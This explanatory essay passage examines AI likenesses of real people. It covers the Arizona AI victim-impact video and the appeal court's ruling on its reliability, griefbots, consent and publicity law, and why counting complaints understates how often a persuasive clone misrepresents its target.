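Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) quotes the judge as saying "I loved that AI". He added that Pelkey's forgiveness seemed genuine and fitted what the speakers had told him about Pelkey's character. He also said he hadn't heard Pelkey ask for the longest possible sentence. He then imposed the maximum, ten and a half years. The prosecution had asked for nine years and the defence for seven.

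The video's match with the speeches the judge had heard that day is weak evidence that it was true to Pelkey, because the speakers were his friends and relatives, including the relative who wrote the script. If the family had been wrong about how Pelkey would feel towards his killer, their speeches and the video would probably have been wrong in the same way. The Dennett experts had the same difficulty when they judged a model by the books it had learned from.

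When Horcasitas appealed, the state argued that the video was reliable because Wales had been close to her brother, believed he would have said these things, and had written a script consistent with a statement of Pelkey's own, which another brother had read to the court. Only the last reason involves comparing the script with Pelkey's own words, and it is a loose check, since a less forgiving script might also have been consistent with the statement.

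On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence. The three judges wrote that the video showed thoughts "created from the imaginings of the victim's sister" and removed the distinction between what a family believes and what the victim himself thought. The likeness had also called the video "a true representation" of Pelkey, and the judges thought no disclaimer could cure that. They couldn't tell exactly how the video had affected the sentence, but had no doubt that it had.

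Wales thinks the judge has been treated unfairly. She told Gault that the judge spoke for about half an hour and mentioned the video once, though Bot Mutiny found several references to it in the remarks that the appeal judges reproduced. She also argued that courts took about 15 years to accept photographs, and that families should have every opportunity to convey a whole life in a two-hour hearing.

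The comparison with photography only partly supports her. A photograph can mislead, but it begins with something that happened in front of a camera. The appeal judges made this distinction too. They did not object to the real footage of Pelkey in the video, and they contrasted the AI likeness with photographs from an earlier case that showed a murdered police officer's children at his grave.

The case is going back for resentencing. Wales told Gault that she was prepared to read the same script aloud herself, which she said would be lawful. The judge would then hear the words as a sister's belief about her brother, rather than as his own. Horcasitas's lawyer had objected to the video, telling ABC15 that nobody could know what Pelkey was actually going to say.

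### What the bereaved can recognise

The video helped Pelkey's family. Wales said it felt like "a true representation of the man we knew" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). In OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot* (2025), she said it was cathartic to work on his voice, trim his beard and add laughs. Afterwards she felt able to look at photographs of him again, and her teenage son got to hear his uncle say goodbye.

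These benefits are real whether or not Pelkey would have forgiven his killer. But Wales had written the words herself to sound like her brother, so her sense that they were true to him was hardly an independent check. The benefits she described also came partly from making the video, which is different from using a finished griefbot.

In conversation, a griefbot has to produce sentences that no relative has written or approved. The bereaved can recognise a nickname, a favourite joke or a familiar story, and they can reject a wrong date. But they may also ask a question because the dead person never discussed it, such as whether he would have forgiven them for missing the funeral or what he would think of a new partner. They then have much less to go on in judging the answer.

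Whether people recognize someone in a clone also depends on which side of that person they knew, just as the emulation of Wellyanto's lead author had a different manner depending on which messages his team gave it. A man's widow and his brother could find different griefbots of him convincing without either being mistaken about him.

Zhou and colleagues treat emulations of people in the user's private life as the most sensitive use of their software. They warn of emotional over-attachment, simulation without consent and misuse of private chats, and recommend that the files stay on the user's own computer, where the user can edit or delete them. But edits can also make a griefbot less faithful. A son who finds his father's griefbot too critical can tell the software that his father would never say that, and the griefbot will become kinder even if the father would have said it, because he is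 no longer alive to correct the change.

A griefbot can be partly tested even after the person has died. A family could build it without the last six months of a man's messages, give it the messages he received in that time, and compare its replies with his. This would show how well it predicted his opinions while he was alive, but not what he would have thought of anything that happened later. Someone who wants to leave a griefbot behind could go further and grade its answers before dying, including those to questions the family is likely to ask.

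### What consent and the law decide

Griefbots and workplace clones both draw on private messages, which involve other people besides the target. Wellyanto and colleagues note that commercial assistants can now connect to people's message archives, and that the strongest public objection to one such release was made on behalf of these other people, who had never agreed. Leaving out their messages would protect them somewhat, but it would make the target's replies much harder to interpret, since a reply like "Absolutely not" means little without the question.

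Zhou and colleagues want the person being emulated to take part, and the builder to limit which sources are used and how long anyone keeps them. They add that storing a skill locally doesn't make its sources lawful. These limits affect the emulation's quality as well as privacy. If a colleague agrees to share her design documents but not her chats, her work file will be built mostly from polished conclusions, without the arguments that led to them.

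The law that Angwin relies on gives living people control over the use of their names in commercial clones. New York requires written consent before anyone uses a living person's name, picture or voice for advertising or trade. Under California's common law, as Angwin describes it, a claimant must show that the defendant used her identity to its own advantage without her consent, and that this injured her.

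Accuracy isn't on that list, so a perfect emulation of Angwin's editing would have needed her consent just as much as a poor one. An expert who has licensed a clone can't object on grounds of consent when it misstates her views, and would have to rely on her contract. Users can therefore infer from a licence that the expert agreed to the clone, but not that she has checked its answers.

The Arizona ruling bears more directly on fidelity because the appeal judges considered whether the video was reliable. It concerns sentencing in one state and doesn't stop a family from making such a video or watching it at home. Its reasoning could still guide the makers of clones, who can often avoid the worst confusion by having the clone describe the person's likely views in the third person. For example, "Her notes suggest she would object" shows that the objection is uncertain, which "I object" in her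 voice would not.

### Why complaints are a poor measure

Companies can easily count subscribers, conversations and complaints, but none of these shows how often a clone is wrong about its target. Suppose an expert's clone gives 1,000 answers a month, and 100 of them contradict what she thinks. If followers notice one such error in 20, she receives five complaints. The company then switches to a model that writes more persuasively but is wrong twice as often. If followers now notice only one error in 50, complaints fall to four:

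complaints = answers × error rate × share of errors noticed

before: 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 5

after: 1,000 × 0.20 × 0.02 = 4

The company would see fewer complaints and might conclude that the clone had improved. If the expert instead spent a few hours each month marking 100 randomly chosen answers, she would expect to find about 10 errors before the change and 20 after it. To find out whether the clone had learned anything specific to her, she could also mark answers from the same model without her material, mixed in so that she didn't know which were which.
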